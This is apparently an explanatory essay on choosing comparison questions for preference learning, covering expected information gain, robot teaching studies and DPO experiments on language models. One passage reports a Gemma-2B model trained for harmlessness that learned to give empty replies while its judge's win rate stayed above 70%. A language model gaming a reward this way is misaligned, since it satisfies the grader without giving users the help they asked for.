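Under the usual model, a wider gap between the options makes a better question, so the robot asks its owner to choose between not moving and moving at a reckless speed. Under the confidence-aware model, it asks the owner to choose between speeds of 4 and 6.

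For a bell-curve posterior, Nadagouda and colleagues calculate the best pair directly instead of scoring a long list. As in Canal and colleagues' rule, the pair should be balanced, with its midpoint at the posterior mean, and the items should differ along the direction of greatest uncertainty. A one-dimensional search then finds the best distance between them. As a rule of thumb, each item's distance from the midpoint should be about the square root of the total variance. The plate-clearing robot's posterior has a standard deviation of 1 m/s, so the rule gives 4 and 6 m/s.

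However, the formula depends only on the *ratio* of D(p) to D(q), so it has no fixed scale. Once the robot has narrowed the favourite speed to 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, the same calculation selects a question comparing those two speeds, with an EIG of 0.78 bits and a predicted 97% chance of a correct answer. Bıyık and colleagues criticised volume removal for choosing questions like this, where people can't perceive the difference between the options. Their formula for "About Equal" answers includes a smallest noticeable difference. The confidence-aware model has no such threshold, so the robot avoids near-identical pairs early in learning but asks about them later.

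Nadagouda and colleagues ran three sets of tests, none of which checked whether people answer this way. With simulated users, their method located the ideal point better than a rival method for constructing pairs when answers were noisy, and about as well when answers had almost no noise. They concede that the rival wasn't a perfect baseline, because it was built for a different response model.

The second set used real, previously recorded choices that three people had made between summaries of Reddit posts, so the method had to pick from existing pairs. It discarded most of them with a quick filter and predicted preferences about as well as a method that scored every pair, but took much less time. This result is mainly about speed, since both methods look for the pair with the highest mutual information.

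In the third, the method tuned three settings of a controller that steers a simulated wheeled robot along a curved path, and it had the lowest tracking error in every experiment. But the judge was a program that compared tracking errors, and its choices became more reliable as the gap between the errors grew. Its answers therefore can't support the claim that people lose their common ground for comparison when items are very dissimilar.

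### When a teacher overlooks something

People can also misjudge a clear pair by attending to the wrong part of it. Someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a kitchen may keep it well clear of the hot stove and give little thought to the people nearby. Merker and colleagues start from this problem, which they attribute to limited working memory. The robot first learns from demonstrations and then asks for comparisons, as in one of the methods in Bıyık's thesis. If the person neglected a feature in the demonstrations, the robot starts its questions with a confident but wrong belief about that feature.

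Such a belief can badly distort EIG. Suppose careless demonstrations have convinced the household robot that its owner puts a weight of about zero on distance from people, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Asking the owner to compare two trajectories that differ only by one metre of distance would correct the robot, but it avoids this question because the EIG is only about 0.007 bits. The EIG is low because the robot is already sure that the owner won't care about the difference. If the standard deviation were 2, the same question would have an EIG of about 0.33 bits.

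Merker and colleagues' method begins by sorting the features into three groups. An earlier method of theirs detects neglected features from statistical patterns in the demonstrations. To find irrelevant ones, such as the distance to a banana, they ask a language model ten times whether each feature matters for the task and take a majority vote. The robot then uses the groups twice:

| Feature | Starting belief about its weight | Assumed attention after an explanation |
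|---|---|---|
| Well taught | As the demonstrations left it | None |
| Neglected | Flat, so only answers to comparisons can set it | Full |
| Irrelevant | Close to zero, more tightly if more of the votes agreed | None |

The middle column shows the *informed prior*. Its only large remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so ordinary EIG scores pairs that differ on those features highest.

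The last column describes what happens when the robot adds a sentence to the question, such as "The robot is uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks the person to focus on that. To predict the answer, Merker and colleagues replace the single noise scale β in the Bradley–Terry model with one for each feature:

P(chooses A) = σ(Σ βᵢ × wᵢ × [φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B)])

A feature with βᵢ = 0 has no effect on the choice, as if the person hadn't noticed it. After an explanation, the robot sets βᵢ to zero for every feature except the neglected ones. A pair that matches on the neglected features then has an EIG of zero, even if the two options differ greatly in other ways.

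### Gains from the informed prior

The simulations used two scenes, in which an arm carried either a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors. The simulated teacher neglected one or two of the relevant features, which gives 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. Merker and colleagues measured success by the true reward of the 20 trajectories that the learned reward function rated highest.

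Averaged over all 20 combinations, the informed prior beat standard EIG by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Both methods chose questions by information gain and differed only in what the robot believed before the first question.

Merker and colleagues also checked where the benefit came from. A prior that only pushed the irrelevant features towards zero helped less, and much of the benefit therefore came from discarding wrong inferences from the demonstrations about the neglected features. Summarising the demonstrations as a bell curve, which the informed prior also requires, was slightly harmful by itself.

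Another variant kept the misleading belief but chose each question to maximise information about the neglected features alone. This resembles proposals by Lindner and colleagues and others to ask only about what affects behaviour. The variant also recovered the true reward more slowly than the informed prior, probably because narrowing what the questions target doesn't correct the belief. If a robot's belief about distance is confident but wrong, every question has an expected information gain about distance close to zero, whether or not the robot also counts information about other features.

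The method depends on correctly sorting features into well-taught and neglected ones. When it misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage, and the robot needed several answers to recover.

In one experiment, a real robot arm carried a knife past a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the arm carried the blade noticeably closer to the cat after ten questions with the standard method than with the informed prior. All the methods did similarly well when the demonstrations had neglected where the knife pointed, partly because the candidate trajectories varied so much in direction that almost any pair was informative about it.

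### Attention to one thing at the expense of another

Explanations had mixed results in simulation. Adding an explanation to the informed prior made little difference when there were two neglected features. When there was one, the robot improved over the first few questions and then got worse. With the standard prior, the robot did worse with explanations than with standard EIG in all four settings, even though the explanations named the right features.

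An owner who looks only at distance will usually pick the trajectory that stays farther away, no matter how slow it is. From such answers the robot learns that distance matters, but not how much speed the owner would give up for it. Merker and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to one, which makes the problem worse. If the estimated weight on distance climbs to 0.9, the weight on speed can't exceed 0.44, even if the demonstrations had correctly put it at 0.8. Answers based only on distance can therefore keep lowering the estimated weight on speed, with no other answers to raise it again.

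Explanations did better in the study with people. Twelve participants compared simulated trajectories of the coffee-carrying arm, with and without the informed prior and with and without explanations. In each condition they answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The robot had poor information about distance from the laptop in one task and about distance from the person in the other. Both the prior and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward. Each helped about the same amount alone, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

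With explanations, participants found the questions easier to answer and understood their purpose better. Their average workload fell from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. However, they didn't feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their preference for explanations wasn't statistically significant. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others. Another liked balancing the features without help, an ability that the simulations suggest explanations can suppress.

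Explanations helped people after ten questions, although they had hurt simulated users with one neglected feature. This is probably because the simulated users weighed all the features perfectly without an explanation, while real people don't and so have more to gain from a cue. People may also still pay some attention to the other features after the robot has told them what to look at.

The study leaves out several steps of the method. Participants gave no demonstrations, so the study simulated the neglect and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features instead of having it detect them. Participants worked from four stated goals, such as keeping the cup upright, and the score measured how well the robot recovered a reward function based on those goals. The results show that people can apply given goals more accurately when the robot tells them where to look, but not whether such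 prompting changes an owner's own preferences.

Answering comparisons took less physical effort than correcting a robot by moving its arm. Participants rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8 out of 100, while a separate group of twelve rated that of corrections at 31.7. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the two groups.

### Questions that show what the robot has learned

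A robot's owner forms an impression of what it has learned from the questions it asks. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) argue in *Here's What I've Learned* that questions chosen for EIG can give a false impression. Their example is a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question compares a trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and doesn't stack them. The owner reasonably concludes that the robot still hasn't learned to stack.

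They assume that people expect a robot's questions to resemble its plans. If both options do the same thing on some feature, people infer that the robot has learned that feature, and if the options differ, that it is unsure. To turn this into a formula, they summarise the robot's current knowledge as z, the average and the spread of each feature over the behaviours it might now carry out. The viewer considers a question Q likely if its own average and spread are close to z:

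P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(average, spread of Q) − z‖²)

Applying Bayes' rule to the last few questions gives the viewer's belief about what the robot knows. A *revealing* question raises the viewer's belief in the robot's actual state as much as possible.

A question can show a person clearly what the robot is unsure about and still teach the robot nothing. Suppose the robot shows two trajectories that both stack the dishes, one starting low and ending high and the other starting high and ending low. The person can see that the robot is unsure about height. But both trajectories have the same average height, so a reward function based on average height gives them the same reward, and the expected information gain (EIG) is zero. In simulations with 100 users, a robot that asked only revealing questions learned about as slowly as one that asked at random. A robot that chose questions only to maximize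 EIG showed people no more about what it knew than one that asked at random.

Habibian and colleagues therefore add the two scores:

score = EIG + λ × (viewer's belief in the robot's actual state)

A larger λ makes the questions more revealing and the learning slower. With λ = 1, the robot learned as fast as with EIG alone and revealed its knowledge about as well as a robot that chose questions only to reveal what it knew. In the dishes example, the λ = 1 robot would show one trajectory that stays low and another that starts high and comes down to stack. As the robot learns, every question's EIG shrinks and the second term dominates, so the questions look increasingly like demonstrations of what the robot has learned. The approach needs people to remember about three questions, because in the simulations one was not enough.

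People do seem to read questions this way. In an online survey, 50 participants correctly identified the features the robot was unsure about after watching only its questions. Ten other people taught a real robot arm three tasks in person and found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing than questions chosen by EIG alone. They noticed no significant difference in what the robot finally learned, though a study of ten people could easily miss a moderate one.

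Another ten participants taught a robot to sort cups while Habibian and colleagues secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. Participants who answered the combined questions noticed that the robot had not learned this. When the questions were chosen by EIG alone, participants were unsure whether the robot had learned anything, even the parts of the task it had learned.

Some participants still didn't know what to focus on when the two options differed in more than one way. Merker and colleagues' explanations address this confusion. Habibian and colleagues suspect that a question meant to gather information should vary only one feature. Such questions would be clearer, but the robot would never ask about trade-offs between features.

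### How much of this is still information gain

A defender of EIG can reply that most of these improvements don't change the rule. Nadagouda and colleagues maximise mutual information under a different response model. Merker and colleagues use the estimator from *Asking Easy Questions* and change only the prior and the attention given to each feature. Even Baum and Lang's blurred digits would have zero EIG under a response model in which people guess when they see a blur.

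For these cases the reply is correct, and the variant that asked only about neglected features supports it, since there a new score didn't make up for a bad belief. But accepting the reply also means accepting much of what the critics want. The formula for EIG doesn't show that people see a blur or forget about the person beside the stove. Somebody has to find that out by studying people and then build it into the model, and if they get it wrong, EIG will lead to the wrong questions.

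Explanations fit the reply less well because they change how the person answers, not just how the robot predicts the answer. EIG could still handle them if the robot treated each pair as two possible questions, one with the explanation and one without. At first, the version with the explanation might score higher if people answer it more reliably. Once the robot had learned that distance mattered, it could learn how the owner trades distance against speed only by letting the owner weigh both, so it would have reason to drop the explanation. Dropping it might prevent the decline that Merker and colleagues saw in simulation. They leave such schemes to future work and warn that changing the instructions midway could confuse people.

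EIG doesn't account for the effort of answering. *INQUIRE*, by Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, lets a robot choose between kinds of question as well as between pairs, and divides each question's EIG by the logarithm of a cost, which is 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no rating. Because of the logarithm, a demonstration has to provide only 1.9 times as much information as a rating to be worth asking for, not four times. With these costs, the robot asked for more ratings. But the method assigns the same cost to confusing and easy comparisons, and the tests used only a simulated teacher that never made mistakes.

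EIG also does not measure whether people can tell when to stop. In another of Habibian and colleagues' tasks, participants taught a robot to stack dishes and could stop answering questions when they thought it was ready. The robot was usually ready after two to four answers. When EIG alone chose the questions, participants never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all twelve. With the combined score, they stopped after about six.

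## The case for random pairs or pairs of clearly unequal quality

A sharper posterior over reward functions is useful to a company training a chatbot only if it leads to better replies, and sceptics of active selection doubt that it does. A modern language model has already learned from its training text what polite or accurate answers look like, so the comparisons mostly steer it towards things it can already do. Almost any varied set of comparisons, including random pairs, might be enough for that. Random pairs also take almost no computation to choose and need no ensemble. Because they don't depend on the system's current reward estimates, a confident mistake in those estimates can't steer selection away from the comparisons that would correct it.

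Two tests from 2026 support the sceptics. Both use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on the chosen and rejected replies themselves, without a separate reward model. DPO gives each reply y an *implicit reward*

r(y) = c × log [P_now(y) / P_start(y)]

P_start(y) is the probability the model assigned to reply y before this training, P_now(y) is the probability it assigns now, and c is a constant. Training raises the Bradley–Terry probability of the observed choice under these rewards, which pushes the model towards the chosen reply and away from the rejected one.

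### Random pairs against selected pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* used DPO to train four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, the current model wrote several replies to each prompt, an AI judge compared some pairs, and DPO updated the model. One version compared random pairs. The other chose the prompts on which the model's replies had the highest entropy, then the pairs of replies with the largest difference in implicit reward. Both versions used the same number of labels.

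The experiments covered 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three runs of each. The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's. With OpenAI's GPT-5 models as judges, random pairs gave a higher win rate than selected pairs in all six combinations, by 3 to 19 percentage points. With three smaller reward models as judges, random pairs gave a higher win rate in 11 combinations and selected pairs in 10.

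Some of these win rates are weak evidence that the model's replies improved. When Gemma-2B, a small Google model, was trained for harmlessness with a judge built to score safety, its average reply shrank from 206 characters to none. By step 500, all 16 sampled replies were empty, but the win rate was above 70% because an empty reply is harmless.

Harmlessness training with Gemma-2B also showed the clearest benefit from selection. With random pairs, the model's accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under the safety judge and 12.4 under a weak general judge, but it hardly changed with selected pairs. However, the 9.6-point average loss had a standard deviation of 15.9 over three runs, which is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two almost nothing. Selection may have prevented a collapse, or the three runs with selected pairs may have avoided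 one by chance. On general instructions, by contrast, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on average with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones.

Selection also lengthened each cycle of writing replies, choosing pairs and updating the model from 9 seconds to 181. The extra time is not worth it when an AI judge supplies cheap labels. It would matter much less with paid annotators, because three minutes on one graphics processor costs little compared with a batch of human answers.

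The rule in this test differs greatly from EIG, though. At the first step P_now equals P_start, so every implicit reward is zero and there are no differences to rank. Later, a large difference means training has already moved the model strongly towards one of the two replies. The rule therefore favours pairs that the model already ranks firmly, which usually have low EIG. A large difference in implicit reward also does not reliably indicate a large difference in quality. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between implicit reward margins and the margins that outside reward models assign to the same pairs.

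### Nine ways to pair the replies of thirty models

Melikidze and colleagues tested more methods on a much more varied pool of replies. Thirty open models, from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, answered each of about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicted a reward for every reply, with an upper and a lower bound. Each method then picked two of the thirty replies to each prompt. For all but one method, the researchers used an AI judge's scores to determine which of the two was better. The remaining method assumed which reply was better.

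The researchers used each finished dataset to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, then measured the model's average score in mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat quality. They also trained a fresh reward model on each dataset and tested how well it ranked replies. The table shows the gain over the untrained model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score, and the average quality gap between chosen and rejected replies on the judge's five-point scale.

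| Method | Pair it picks | Quality gap | Gain, fine-tuned model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | A large Qwen model's reply over a tiny one's, with no judge | 1.6 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DRTS | A probable best and a probable worst reply | 2.8 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair that could have the widest gap | 2.6 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst replies after judging all thirty | 3.3 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
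| Random | Any two | 1.0 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random replies and one of the other three | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| DTS | Two replies that are each probably the best | 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain answer | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| MaxMinLCB | The safest favourite and its strongest rival | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the fine-tuned model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was clearly worse than choosing a random one for fine-tuning, and no different for training a reward model. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which are designed to pick pairs with a large quality gap, did far better than random choice for fine-tuning.

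InfoMax and DeltaUCB choose different pairs in this example with made-up numbers. Suppose one reply has a predicted reward of 3 ± 0.2, another has −3 ± 0.2, and two more have 0 ± 1.5 each. InfoMax picks the two replies with uncertain rewards, because the chance that one beats the other could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. DeltaUCB picks the replies at 3 and −3, because in the best case the better one wins 99.8% of the time. The ensemble already predicts that result with near certainty, so the EIG of comparing them is close to zero.

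In the real pool, the erratic replies came mostly from small, older models. The newest large models scored so consistently well that the ensemble's uncertainty about them was low, so InfoMax didn't select their replies. The *chosen* replies in its pairs averaged 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for random pairs. DPO then trained the model towards mediocre writing.

Melikidze and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked less well on pairs chosen by InfoMax than on random pairs, for all four sets of prompts they tried. With another training algorithm, IPO, training on InfoMax's pairs reduced the model's accuracy at school mathematics from 76% to almost zero.

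The advantage of a wide quality gap is less certain. Much of it comes from the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, where the gains are several times larger than on the other benchmarks. Without AlpacaEval 2, the average gains are 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random pairs. With a third algorithm, SimPO, random pairs gained 0.166, close to the 0.181 for DRTS and 0.175 for DeltaUCB. The larger of these differences is about as big as the variation between repeated SimPO runs on one dataset, which is roughly 0.015.

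DRTS and DeltaUCB may have no real lead over random pairs in reward-model training. When Melikidze and colleagues reran the two methods with five random seeds, the average gains were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the single figure for random pairs. Part of the drop may be due to settings, which they had tuned separately for each use of the data.

### Why a wide gap makes a good training pair

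Melikidze and colleagues explain that comparing two replies of clearly different quality gives a less noisy training signal than comparing two similarly strong ones. DTS and MaxMinLCB find excellent replies but then compare them with each other. If the judge scores two such replies 4.9 and 4.7, the difference may come from a quirk of the judge, but DPO still pushes the model toward the higher-scored reply.

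The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which showed in a toy experiment that a model can learn from the difference between two replies even when neither is good. The aim was to make a model use more bold section headings than its initial average of 5.9 per reply. Training it to imitate replies with three headings cut the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer replies with three headings over replies with two raised the average to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. When both replies in a pair had three headings, the average hardly changed.

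The same approach worked at a useful scale. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer replies from a 3-billion-parameter model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, without anyone judging which reply was better. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. A standard recipe that used replies from much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of AI labels reached 63.0.

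A wide gap can also harm the model being trained. Geng and colleagues trained a model on pairs of replies, one from a 72-billion-parameter model and the other from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one, and it got worse. Both replies were far better than anything the trained model wrote itself, and the researchers suspect DPO was teaching it to avoid good behaviour.

They also found that benefits levelled off once the average gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale. This seems inconsistent with the table, where random pairs have a gap of 1.0 and still do much worse than pairs with a gap of 2.6. The two groups used different judges, so their scales may not match. It may also matter that responses from a larger and a smaller model in one family probably differ in much the same way on every prompt, whereas the better response in a random pair can be better for any reason. That would explain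 why DeltaQwen did best at fine-tuning with a gap of only 1.6, and why it produced poor reward models, since a reward model has to detect many kinds of difference.

The pool of candidate replies also matters. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted DRTS to replies from the 15 largest models, which left few bad replies to pair with the good ones, its fine-tuning gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, every candidate came from the model being trained, which may be one reason picking pairs with large margins didn't help there.

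### The case for near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, conclude almost the opposite, that the pairs most worth labelling are near-ties. Their goal is a reward model that gets the direction of every preference right. Once the model can confidently rank reply A above reply B, it doesn't need to estimate how much better A is.

For each pair, the system computes a confidence interval for the reward difference. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the direction is settled. The score of a pair is

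score = half-width of the interval − |estimated difference|

and the system asks about the pair with the highest score. Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 3 ± 2 and another has 0.2 ± 0.6. The first interval runs from 1 to 5, so the score is −1 and the pair needs no more labels. The second includes zero and scores 0.4. If the half-widths are two standard deviations, EIG prefers the first pair, at 0.041 bits against 0.016, because there is more left to learn about the size of the difference. EIG also drifts towards near-ties late in learning, but it never treats a pair as finished just because the direction is known.

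In theory, Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer labels than a rule that always picks the pair with the widest interval. Suppose there are 100 pairs, 99 with a true difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1, and labels on one pair give no information about the others. The widest-interval rule spreads its labels evenly and needs on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 of them. Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1² = 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

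They tested the rule on Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between chatbot replies, training only a final linear layer on top of a frozen language model. Reward models trained on the pairs it selected predicted held-out choices better than models trained on pairs selected at random or by four other rules. They also picked better replies from sets of eight, according to two AI judges, though some of these differences were within the margin of error.

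Being close to a tie doesn't by itself make a pair informative. On artificial data, a rule that chose the pair with the smallest estimated difference did much worse than every other method. The close pairs all tested the same direction in feature space, so the system learned little about the other directions.

A sceptic could fairly question whether this much precision is worth the labels. In the example, about half of the 200 labels go to one pair whose rewards differ by 0.1, on which people would pick the better reply only 52.5% of the time. Choosing the worse reply would lose a tenth of a point of reward. Zhao and Jun answer that a reward model should also rank the second-best reply above the third, not just find the best one. That becomes more important as a language model improves and its replies get closer in quality.

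### One label with two jobs

I think these results are mostly compatible, because the pairs are used for different purposes. In Zhao and Jun's experiment, the labels train a reward model to find the boundary between better and worse. In DPO, each pair also supplies the text that the language model learns to write and the text it learns to avoid. A pair can be excellent for one purpose and poor for the other. For example, InfoMax's pairs of mediocre replies trained reward models as well as random pairs did, but produced much worse chatbots.

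*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) found that uncertain pairs beat random ones. A 9-billion-parameter model wrote 16 replies to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicted the choice between every two replies, and the system asked about the pair on which the predictions varied most. This variance is close to expected information gain but not identical. For a prompt about the sentiment of a remark, the rule picked "positive" against "Neutral". The pair with the least variance was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", which a random draw could easily have produced.

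The annotator's answers to uncertain questions trained a reward model. The language model then learned mainly from the replies with the highest and lowest *estimated* rewards, which gave it pairs with a wide gap in estimated reward and needed no further labels. The version with random queries trained its language model in the same way, so its lower win rate is evidence about the choice of queries.

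Asghari and colleagues report matching the results of 200,000 conventional labels with fewer than 20,000. That comparison overstates the benefit of selecting pairs, because part of the tenfold saving comes from collecting labels as the model improved. The conventional method collected all its labels on replies from the untrained model. The annotator was also simulated, by a large reward model that chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so the method's assumption about how annotators choose was correct.

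Some of the disagreement is harder to explain by differences in task. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept the 10% of pairs in a dataset with the *smallest* implicit reward gaps. Both reward models and DPO models trained on this subset usually beat those trained on the whole dataset. *Less is More* instead recommends giving a pair low priority if any source assigns it a small margin.

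Qi, Xu and Jin's method can't be used to choose which pairs to show people, however, because it subtracts the rejected reply's reward from the chosen reply's, which requires knowing which reply was chosen. The difference is lowest for pairs in which the scoring model gives the rejected reply the higher reward. Those pairs may still have an obvious winner.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, build on that possibility. They favour pairs where the model's implicit margin falls furthest short of the margin an outside reward model assigns. In such pairs, the outside reward model clearly prefers one response and the model being trained does not yet, which is roughly what BALD also selects for. For reward models, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend varied pairs with moderate differences in reward.

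### An experiment that could decide it

Neither of the two 2026 tests that support the sceptics used exact EIG. InfoMax comes closer than the entropy-and-margin rule, but it adds the uncertainties of the two replies and ignores their covariance. Unlike EIG, it can therefore favour two replies with nearly the same wording.

Both tests also used AI judges in place of people. The judge in Melikidze and colleagues' study agreed with human choices 62.7% of the time on a standard set of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. It also gives essentially the same score each time it sees a reply, whereas people are inconsistent on close pairs. With human judges, close pairs might therefore be less useful, and pairs of clearly unequal quality more useful, than in these tests. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

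In a decisive experiment, paid annotators would label equal numbers of pairs chosen in four ways: at random, by EIG computed from an ensemble, by closeness to a tie, and by predicted quality gap. The comparison would be run once with replies from a mixed pool of models and once with replies from the model in training, and all four methods would choose from the same replies each time. Each set of labels would then be used to train one chatbot directly with DPO and another through a reward model, which could be used to select wide-gap pairs for that chatbot's training. People who had not labelled any pairs would compare the finished chatbots, over enough repeated runs to distinguish a collapse from chance variation.

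If pairs chosen by EIG did better than random pairs for training a reward model but worse for DPO, developers could use EIG to choose questions and stop training the policy directly on those pairs. If random pairs did as well with both methods, the sceptics would be right, and the money for selection would be better spent on more labels.

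## What happens when the assumed model of human answers is wrong

Expected information gain (EIG) is an average over answers the person hasn't given yet, so the system uses its response model to estimate how likely each answer is. It uses the same model to update its beliefs when the answer arrives. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, stress that the system depends on the model for both steps. If the model is wrong, the system misjudges how informative each question will be and also misinterprets the answers. A system that chooses pairs at random can still misinterpret the answers, but errors in the model don't affect which pairs it asks about.

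### An overpriced question

Suppose a robot gives two reward functions a probability of one half each. It assumes that its owner's answer to a certain question will point to the right one 95% of the time, so the EIG is 1 − h(0.95) = 0.714 bits. In fact the owner is guessing. Whatever the answer, the robot ends up 95% sure of one reward function, and half the time it is the wrong one. The score in Bernardo's argument for EIG is the logarithm of the probability the robot gives to the true reward function. This score starts at −1 and falls to an average of ½ log₂ 0.95 + ½ log₂ 0.05 = −2.2, so the robot loses an average of 1.2 bits instead of gaining the expected 0.714.

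If the owner is right with probability r, the average change in the score is

r × log₂ (0.95 / 0.5) + (1 − r) × log₂ (0.05 / 0.5) = 0.926r − 3.322(1 − r)

This is zero at r = 0.78. Below that, the robot would do better not to ask.

| True reliability | EIG the robot computes | EIG with the true reliability | Actual average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 90% | 0.714 | 0.531 | 0.501 |
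| 80% | 0.714 | 0.278 | 0.076 |
| 70% | 0.714 | 0.119 | −0.348 |
| 50% | 0.714 | 0 | −1.198 |

When the person's answers were correct 80% of the time, the question provided 0.278 bits of information on average, so the robot had overestimated its value by 0.436 bits. The robot also lost 0.202 bits by trusting the answer too much.

Underestimating how reliable a person's answers are does less harm than overestimating it. A robot that assumes answers are correct 78% of the time, when they are actually correct 95% of the time, still gains an average of 0.55 bits per answer. In this two-way setting, an answer that is more reliable than the robot assumes always helps on average.

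### Why choosing the maximum makes it worse

If the robot chose questions at random, overestimating the accuracy of the owner's answers to one question in a large pool would hardly matter. Suppose ten questions could each separate the same two reward functions. On nine of them the owner is right 85% of the time, as the model correctly predicts, and each yields 0.390 bits. On the tenth the owner guesses, but the model predicts 95% accuracy. A random choice gains 0.231 bits on average, while a robot that maximises EIG picks the tenth question and loses 1.2 bits on average. It then asks the tenth question again, because it computes an EIG of 0.167 bits for repeating it and 0.081 bits for asking any of the others.

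Sampling error inflates the top score in a similar way, but drawing more samples from the posterior fixes that. More samples don't help when the response model is wrong, because every sample goes through that same model.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied how choosing questions by expected information gain can distort what a system learns. To see how this happens, suppose an owner rates how strongly they prefer the faster of two trajectories, and the true rating is x², where x is the difference in speed, between 0 and 1 m/s. The robot assumes that the rating is b × x plus constant noise, so it expects the widest difference to be the most informative. It therefore always asks about x = 1, and b settles at 1. The mean squared error of its predictions over all differences from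 0 to 1 is then 0.033. If it spread its questions evenly, b would settle at 0.75 and the error would be 0.0125. Asking more questions at x = 1 makes the robot more certain that b is 1, but doesn't make its predictions more accurate.

In linear models with constant noise, the answers don't affect which question comes next, so the robot keeps asking about x = 1 whatever the owner says. Sloman and colleagues found that the bias grows with the size of the model's error and shrinks when the assumed noise in the answers is larger. In their simulated preference-learning experiment, adaptive questions did worse than random ones when the model was wrong.

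### How people depart from Bradley–Terry

The Bradley–Terry model uses the same β for every pair and throughout the session, and assumes each error is independent of the last. It also has no term for what the person attends to, which is why Merker and colleagues gave each feature its own β.

The noise may depend on the pair in other ways. Nadagouda and colleagues list several response models, besides their own, for people who choose whichever option is nearer to their ideal. These models differ on which questions the plate-clearing robot's owner, whose favourite speed is 4 m/s, would find easy. With constant noise, choosing between 2 and 8 m/s is much easier than choosing between 4 and 6, because the squared distances from the ideal differ by 12 instead of 4. If noise grows in proportion to the gap between the options, the two choices are equally hard. If reliability decays exponentially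 with the gap, the owner is practically guessing between 2 and 8. In that last case, a robot that assumes constant noise would give the higher score to the question the owner can't reliably answer.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated two kinds of noise. When random error was added directly to the answers, Bayesian active questioning did best. When the person's weights varied from one question to the next, the error grew with the difference between the options, and active questioning beat random questions only if the variation was fairly small. The results were similar when the variation decreased over the session.

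People also press the wrong button. Under Bradley–Terry, a wide enough difference in reward makes an error almost impossible, so a single slip can do a lot of damage. If the model gives an answer a reliability of 99.9%, one slip multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong reward function by 999. Undoing it takes about 13 further questions of 75% reliability. The usual remedy in perception research is a *lapse rate* ε, the share of trials on which the person answers at random:

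P(A) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) × σ(β × [R(A) − R(B)])

*Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* assumes a lapse rate of 2% to account for inattention, blinks and finger errors, which caps the reliability of an answer at 99%. A single slip can therefore change the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of at most 99.

Performance also drifts during a session as people learn the task or their attention wanders, which is common in perception experiments. EIG tends to select easy questions early and near-ties late, when a tired person is least able to tell the options apart.

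Order effects are easier to handle. Suppose that appearing on the left adds one point to an option's reward. A person who really prefers an option by two points then picks it 95% of the time when it is on the left and 73% when it is on the right. Shuffling the sides gives an average of 84%, slightly less than the 88% that Bradley–Terry predicts, and leaves no bias towards either option. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research reporting position effects in AI judges too.

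Context effects break another rule. Under Bradley–Terry, an option's reward doesn't depend on what it is compared with, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Nadagouda and colleagues suspect that people have difficulty with very dissimilar options, which would break this rule, but they did not measure that difficulty.

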